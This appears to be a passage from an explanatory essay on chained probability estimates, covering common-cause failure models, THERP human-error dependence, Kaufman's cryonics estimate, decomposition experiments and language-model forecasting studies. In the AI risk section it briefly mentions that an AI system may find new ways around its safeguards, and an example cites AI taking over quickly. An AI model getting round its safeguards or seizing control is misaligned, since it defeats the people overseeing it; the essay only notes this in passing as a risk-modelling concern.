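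The reviewers recommended concentrating on common causes of failure. Fires, earthquakes, floods, sabotage and major electrical failures are few enough to list, and engineers can protect a plant against each. The reviewers also warned that a common cause could set off a sequence that the analysts had dismissed as too unlikely to study. An analysis that omits such a sequence leaves out an alternative route to an accident.

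### Two pumps and the beta factor

In the simplest explicit model of common-cause failure, a share β (beta) of each part's probability of failure comes from a cause that affects the whole group, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that part. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, the model assumes that the common cause makes every part in the group fail at once.

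Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing when needed, and β is 10 percent. The common cause then has a 0.1 percent chance of disabling both pumps, and each pump has a 0.9 percent chance of failing by itself. The chance that both fail is about:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.11 percent

The chance that both pumps fail is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the 0.01 percent it would be if they failed independently. If the first pump has failed, the second has about an 11 percent chance of failing too, instead of 1 percent.

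A third identical pump would lower the chance of losing every pump only from 0.108 to 0.100 percent, because the common cause would disable it too. If the plant instead used two pumps of different designs, and this halved β to 5 percent, the chance of losing both would fall to 0.06 percent.

In a larger group, such as four pumps, a shared cause may disable only two. The alpha-factor model allows for this by using the fractions of past failure events in which exactly one part failed, exactly two failed, and so on.

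These models cover only the shared causes that an analyst hasn't included separately. NRC guidance defines common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes aren't modeled as separate events. If an earthquake is already a separate event in the fault tree, including it in β as well would count the same dependence twice.

When inspectors find a faulty part, NRC analysts raise the probability that similar parts have the same problem. In the agency's experience, this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk.

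### Five levels of dependence between human errors

People can fail together too. If one technician misunderstands an instruction, the colleague who checks the work may misunderstand it the same way. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed a method for such cases, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), and published it in 1983 in Sandia National Lab's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

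An analyst using THERP first estimates p, the usual probability of an error. The analyst then judges how closely the task is linked to the one before it, using factors including how near they are in space and time and whether the same person does both. Each of five levels of dependence has a formula for the probability of an error when the previous task has gone wrong. The last two columns apply the formulas to three successive checks that each have a 1 percent chance of failing.

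| Dependence | Chance of an error after an error | The same chance when p = 0.01 | Chance that all three checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 1 in 28,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 1 in 4,400 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 390 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

For moderate dependence, the calculation is:

0.01 × 0.151 × 0.151 ≈ 0.00023

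The chance that all three checks fail is then 2.3 in 10,000, about 230 times what it would be if the checks were independent. The same dependence raises the chance that all three go right only from 97.0 to 97.3 percent.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five formulas as one:

chance of an error after an error = a + (1 − a) × p

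The degree of dependence, a, is 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 percent. One way to read the formula is that the first error causes the second with probability a, and otherwise the second error has its usual probability.

The formulas also resemble the rule of succession. Someone who gives the usual error rate, p, as much weight as six earlier cases, and then sees one error, should estimate the chance of another at (1 + 6p)/7, which is THERP's formula for moderate dependence. After a second error, the estimate should rise to (2 + 6p)/8, or 26 percent when p is 0.01. THERP leaves it at 15 percent because its formula depends only on the task immediately before. Learning from both errors would raise the chance that all three checks fail from 2.3 to 3.9 in 10,000.

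An analyst who understands the cause doesn't need the five levels. In an example from Swain and Guttmann, a technician uses the same test equipment to adjust three safety instruments. There is a 1 percent chance that he sets up the equipment incorrectly, and half of those mistakes are small and half large. If the mistake is small, he has a 10 percent chance of misadjusting all three instruments without becoming suspicious. If it is large, the chance is only 0.1 percent, because the instruments will seem to need surprisingly big changes. The chance of three wrong settings is then:

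0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 5 in 10,000

The numbers are hypothetical, but a reader can question each of them separately, which is harder to do with a label such as "moderate".

### How far do these rules rest on judgement?

Nuclear plants keep records of failed pumps and valves, and an international database collects cases in which several parts failed together. Analysts can use these records to estimate how often a failure spreads to similar parts, so they don't have to rely on intuition alone. They still have to decide which past cases are relevant to a particular plant.

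THERP has much less data behind it. Swain and Guttmann chose formulas whose answers seemed believable to them. When errors are rare, the formulas put the chance of a second error after a first at about 5, 15 or 50 percent for low, moderate or high dependence. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look unrealistically unlikely, and levels of about 25, 50 and 75 percent because even low dependence then made too much difference. They advised analysts to use real data wherever any existed and to be suspicious of very small joint probabilities.

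Engineers have used the formulas unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park tested them with records of students who had started up a simulated reactor. They list eight pairs of actions with estimated degrees of dependence from 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level of 14.3 percent.

These results are weak evidence that THERP's levels are too low. Each pair of actions had only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in one or two of them. Every pair in the list had at least one double failure, so pairs with little dependence may be missing.

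Yang and Park also assumed a usual error rate of 0.1 percent, because the students' own rates might already include the effects of earlier errors. But the students made far more errors than that. In one pair of actions, the second failed in 53 percent of the trials in which the first had failed, which gives a degree of dependence of 53 percent at the assumed rate. The second action failed in about a third of all trials, and using that rate instead lowers the degree of dependence to 30 percent.

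THERP also models only positive dependence. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, note that an error can make a later success more likely. For example, an operator who notices a slip may take more care with the next task.

### What changes when the system is an AI?

Several groups have recently tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why they couldn't simply copy the methods used for reactors. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and lines, but a neural network doesn't divide easily into parts like these. An AI system, unlike a pump, may also find new ways around its safeguards.

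In their method, assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They choose broad bands for likelihood and severity instead of exact probabilities. Bands avoid false precision when data are scarce, but they don't remove the problem of dependence. In the example of the three checks, going from zero to complete dependence multiplies the answer by 10,000, which could easily move a risk into a different band.

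Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models for AI assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

Jackson and colleagues compare two recent proposals. One divides an attack into steps, asks experts how much AI would change the chance of success at each, and simulates the total damage. The other uses a Bayesian network to account for dependence between steps. The number of probabilities this network needs can grow exponentially, and a standard network can't represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack.

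Jackson and colleagues list how to model dependence with reasonable effort as an unsolved problem. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that could be correlated, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Estimating all these correlations can add so much uncertainty that the more detailed model is no better than the simple one. Researchers also haven't agreed on which kind of model suits which risk, how to combine test results with expert opinion, or how to cover enough scenarios.

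The hardest problem is checking the estimates. People who model floods can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and near-misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much changing the inputs changes the result, and comparing several models built on different assumptions. These tests can show that an estimate is fragile, but models can also agree because they share the same error.

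An AI forecaster could borrow THERP's levels of dependence, but would have no failure records to help choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog reaches his 2.6 percent estimate by multiplying the chances that five protections fail, which he puts at 90, 30, 30, 40 and 80 percent. He says these numbers are already conditional, in which case they need no correction for dependence. If they were marginal instead, and each of the last three failures depended on the one before it, moderate dependence would raise the estimate to 4.3 percent and high dependence to 11 percent.

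## Does breaking a question into steps make forecasts more accurate?

When Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, he most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. He called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" and said Silver had done nothing on that scale.

Kaufman made the estimate in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) to decide whether to sign up for cryonics, which would cost about $300 a year. He thought he would pay at most $10,000 a year for guaranteed revival, so signing up was worth it only if cryonics had at least a 3 percent chance of working. He then listed 31 things that could go wrong and gave each a probability. The numbers below come from the version he posted on LessWrong three days later, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011).

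| Part of the process | Failures listed | Example | Chance that something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen | 13 | Freezing doesn't preserve everything that matters (50%) | 86% |
| Staying frozen | 7 | Society falls apart (20%) | 80% |
| Being revived | 10 | Nobody develops a way to read the frozen brain (50%) | 93% |
| Anything else | 1 | | 5% |

The chance that everything goes well is then:

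0.137 × 0.199 × 0.068 × 0.95 ≈ 0.18 percent

That is 1 in 567, far below the 1 in 33 he needed.

### Did Kaufman condition his estimates?

According to a footnote to the estimate, each probability is conditional on nothing earlier on the list having gone wrong. One pair of numbers in Kaufman's later spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*, supports this. He gave a 40 percent chance that every cryonics company would go out of business, then only a 10 percent chance that the company he had chosen would. A reader objected that one company must be more likely to fail than all of them. But the 10 percent makes sense only as a conditional probability, covering futures in which at least one company survives.

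It is harder to tell whether Kaufman adjusted his numbers enough. A commenter under a repost of Yudkowsky's piece pointed out that on Kaufman's numbers, only about 3 percent of customers get frozen and stay frozen. The commenter argued that such a surprising success would need an explanation, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nine of the ten obstacles to revival less likely. The commenter also doubted that anyone could properly condition each of about 30 steps on all the earlier ones.

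Suppose Kaufman should have halved nine of those ten probabilities of failure, leaving unchanged only the 3 percent chance that simulating a person is impossible. The chance of getting through the revival steps then rises from 7 to 30 percent, and the overall chance rises from 1 in 567 to about 1 in 130. The original estimate would have been too low by a factor of more than four, but Kaufman still shouldn't have signed up.

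Kaufman also saw no likely alternative route. He expected scientists to scan the frozen brain and simulate it on a computer. Some readers suggested that scientists could repair and revive the body instead. Kaufman gave this less than a 0.1 percent chance, because the chemicals that protect cells during freezing are toxic. Another reader gave roughly a 1 percent chance to beings elsewhere in a multiverse copying the preserved person. It is hard to know what evidence could support that number, but an alternative route with even a 0.18 percent chance would double Kaufman's estimate.

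### One list, six answers

On a bus trip in December 2012, Kaufman asked five other people for their probabilities on a shorter list of 24 questions. Everyone chose a number before hearing anyone else's. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) gives the results. The last column is the geometric mean of each person's 24 chances of success.

| Person | Chance that freezing doesn't preserve enough | Overall chance of revival | Average chance of success at each step |
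|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0% | 65% | 98% |
| Jim | 35% | 20% | 94% |
| Mick | 15% | 11% | 91% |
| Julia | 60% | 4% | 88% |
| Ben | 33% | 2% | 85% |
| Kaufman | 95% | 0.07% | 74% |

Kelly was evidently willing to give many near-certain probabilities, so a long list doesn't force everyone to a tiny final probability. The list could still have lowered all six estimates. In the LessWrong comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Yudkowsky argued that people assign more probability to failure when someone splits it into smaller categories. He said he could make success look almost certain by grouping the failures together and splitting up the ways to succeed. Kaufman replied that people had given most of the failures almost no probability, and that a few questions accounted for most of the result.

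Jim's answers offer a rough test. In 2011 a reader named Jim sorted Kaufman's 31 failures into eight categories, and his probabilities for them implied a 29 percent chance of success. If he was the same Jim who answered on the bus, tripling the number of steps lowered his estimate only to 20 percent. But he had 15 months between the two estimates to change his mind, and on the bus he heard other people's answers after each question.

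The largest disagreement was about whether freezing preserves enough of the brain. Kaufman put the chance that it doesn't at 95 percent, and Ben put it at 33 percent. With Ben's number, Kaufman's final answer would have risen from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 112. Kaufman had become much more pessimistic after reading a neuroscientist's argument that freezing destroys information in the connections between brain cells. That is why his final probability was lower than in 2011, even though he used fewer steps. The group could see from the list which question to argue about, which they couldn't have seen from six overall guesses.

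Kaufman's number can be compared with a direct estimate. According to *What is the probability of cryonics working?*, 436 forecasters on the website Metaculus collectively gave a 5.8 percent chance that someone who dies and is frozen today will wake up, down from around 30 percent in 2021. Nobody knows whether 5.8 percent is closer to the truth than Kaufman's number, so the comparison can't show whether breaking the question into steps makes the forecast more accurate.

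### Sales funnels

Kaufman said chains work well for businesses estimating how many people will buy something. They list the steps a customer goes through, estimate the share who continue at each step, and multiply those shares. He said this does much better than guessing the final share directly, though he gave no figures.

Suppose 1,000 people visit an online shop, 200 put something in their basket, 100 of those go to the checkout, and 60 of those pay. The shop's rates are 20, 50 and 60 percent, which multiply to 6 percent. Each rate is automatically conditional, because the shop counts only the people who reached that step. With thousands of past customers, the shop can measure these rates instead of imagining what people would do.

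Forecasters rarely have such records for every step in a chain about a unique event, but they may have them for some. Kaufman used American mortality statistics to estimate a 6 percent chance of dying too suddenly to be frozen. In those statistics, accidents caused about 5 percent of deaths and homicide 0.8 percent. Someone who makes a single estimate of the chance that cryonics will work can easily overlook data like this.

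### Experiments on estimating in parts

Researchers have tested whether people judge probabilities better in parts, but often with a different calculation from a chain. To estimate the probability of A, a person chooses a related event B and combines three judgements:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how the random error in a combined estimate depends on the judgements that go into it. Suppose B has a 50 percent chance, and A has a 70 percent chance if B happens and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. If each of these three judgements is typically off by 10 percentage points, independently of the others, the combined estimate of A's chance is typically off by about 8 points. If A's chances are instead 90 percent with B and 10 percent without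 it, the combined estimate is typically off by about 11 points, so a direct estimate with a typical error of 10 points would be slightly better.

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested this kind of calculation in two experiments. Graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by combining estimates conditioned on a related event. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when students answered the questions again. Kleinmuntz and colleagues concluded that the calculation reduced random error and made the estimates less extreme.

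That is evidence for breaking up questions, but the benefit may not carry over to long chains. The formula takes a weighted average, so its result always lies between the two conditional probabilities for A. A chain's product usually gets smaller as steps are added, and any tendency to guess the steps' probabilities too low compounds.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied estimates made by multiplication. They asked 280 people to estimate quantities listed in almanacs. Some estimated each quantity directly, and others estimated parts that multiply to give it. The next table shows five of the ten quantities. An error factor of 2 means an estimate was twice or half the correct number.

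| Quantity | Correct answer | Typical error factor, direct | Typical error factor, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US each year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

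Estimating in parts was more accurate for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, and less accurate for three of the four smaller ones. For the large quantities, dividing one error factor by the other gives a typical improvement of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the factors instead.

They thought multiplication helped because people have little feeling for numbers in the millions. For the same reason, they expected direct estimates of extremely small numbers to be too high, which would favour using chains for very unlikely events. But they didn't test any small numbers, and none of their tasks involved a sequence of future events in which success at one step should change the estimate for the next.

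MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction, and recommends breaking up a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. Kaufman's step about sudden death easily meets this condition. But his step about whether a future society would want to run a simulation of him, assuming the earlier steps had gone well, may be as hard to judge as the original question.

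### Evidence from forecasters and language models

Forecasting tournaments could provide better evidence, because the answers to their questions become known. In a discussion quoted under Yudkowsky's reposted piece, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran forecasting tournaments, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time". The participant didn't remember anyone finding the method inaccurate. This makes it hard to believe that chains always ruin a forecast. But good forecasters might succeed despite the method, or use it only where it works, and we can't tell from one person's recollection whether either is true.

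*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the accuracy of four language models on 100 questions about events in late 2024, using 38 different instructions. The table shows how three instructions to break the problem up changed the Brier score, relative to a plain request for a probability. A negative change means better accuracy.

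| Instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45.3% | |
| Break up the event | 46.0% | +0.007 |
| Break up the time period | 43.7% | −0.008 |
| Make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from simpler parts) | 45.6% | +0.008 |

All three changes in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Breaking up the event also didn't lower the average forecast. It should have if the models had split each event into required steps and given every step a middling probability. But a model asked to break up an event may not split it into a chain of required steps, or may not multiply their probabilities.

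Instructions to update explicitly did worse. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning raised the Brier score by 0.030. In a second experiment with six models, an instruction written by superforecasters raised it by 0.023. The model had to think of two or three related statements and give new odds for the event assuming each was true. A chain of probabilities needs this kind of conditioning, so the result is a reason for caution, but these models are now old. Newer models update much better when they can reason and run code (see the section on direct estimates).

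In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that breaking questions into smaller ones made forecasts more accurate. They took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five smaller questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, then Gemini 3 Pro read the results and forecast the original question. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the smaller questions. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 500 questions, the forecasts made with smaller questions scored better 94.4 percent of the time.

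Gemini used the smaller forecasts as extra information instead of multiplying them. The research behind them was more extensive and two days more recent, so the gain might have come from additional facts. But the scores suggest another explanation. Additional facts should have improved both Gemini's calibration and its ability to separate events that happened from events that didn't, whereas the smaller questions improved its calibration but slightly reduced that ability.

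Low forecasts also had an advantage on the full set of 1,499 questions, because only 29 percent of the events happened, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 37 to 42 percent. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, it almost never carried it out within the next three months. Working through a chain of steps could remind a forecaster how many approvals and deadlines such a plan involves. But on questions like these, a method that makes every forecast somewhat too low could also beat one that makes them too high.

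Some systems break up the evidence instead of the event. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecaster that starts with a probability and adjusts it separately for each relevant factor. People can check every adjustment, but the calculation assumes that the factors are independent once the outcome is known. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two news reports each seem to triple the odds. Treated as independent, the reports raise the event's probability to 90 percent, but if both repeat the same leak, the probability should be 75 percent. Ignoring dependence can therefore make this kind of forecast too high as easily as too low.

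### Is "fallacy" the wrong word?

Some defenders of chains coined the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the opposite mistake, believing that the chain rule is false. They accept that people misjudge conditional probabilities and treat optional steps as necessary, but they complain that others remember the name of the fallacy and forget to look for these mistakes. Another critic of the name saw no evidence that chains often make people underconfident, and worried more about people trusting badly thought-out models too much.

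The defenders are right about the chain rule, so critics need a reason to distrust the numbers that people put into it. The 2023 LessWrong post that blamed underestimated dependence describes alternative routes as a weak general objection, because the outcomes people usually discuss are unlikely to happen without most of the listed steps. A better reason it gives is that one habit of thought can affect several estimates. Someone who expects sudden jumps in technology may find it more likely both that AI will be hard to make safe and that it will take over quickly. A sceptic who imagines that the first is true still won't think like someone who expects jumps.

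The author's main reason resembles Soares's argument that early successes are evidence for whoever predicted them. The author adds that a sceptic should trust such a person more even without understanding their reasoning, and compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. The trader should then hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, although nothing about Boeing has changed. In support, the author cites a mathematical result that as a simple process produces more and more true statements, an idealised reasoner's confidence in its next statement approaches certainty. The result does not establish how confident to be after only five steps.

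A commenter argued that a six-step chain is at least 90 percent likely to give an answer that is far too low. The commenter supposed that a skilled forecaster has a 90 percent chance of not underestimating the first step, then 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 percent for the next five, which multiply to 8 percent. This argument undermines itself, because it is also a six-step chain of mostly middling probabilities. It also treats a slight underestimate at one step as enough to ruin the answer, and ignores overestimates that could cancel it.

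### What would a proper test look like?

Nobody in this dispute has measured how often real chains come out too low. Kaufman asked in 2016 for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. Famous examples are a biased sample. People remember Silver's 2 percent because Trump won, and they have little reason to discuss a chain that gave 2 percent to a candidate who lost. Even if 2 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated, one in 50 will look foolish afterwards.

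A collection of old chains would avoid this problem if researchers chose them without looking at the results, but it would have to be large. Suppose 100 chains for unrelated events give an average probability of 5 percent. If that average is right, about five of the events will happen, and the chance of ten or more is only 3 percent. If the true average is 10 percent, the chance of ten or more is still only about 55 percent. So a test of 100 chains could easily fail to show that the method halves people's estimates.

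Researchers could learn more from an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to give direct estimates or to build chains of three, six or twelve steps for the same events, and then compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Language models make this easier, since the system that Bosse and colleagues built can write and resolve thousands of questions. Researchers could also check individual steps, but they can test a conditional forecast only if all the earlier steps happened. If each step has a 50 percent chance, only one chain in 32 reaches its sixth step, so the late estimates, which require the most imagination, would be the hardest to check.
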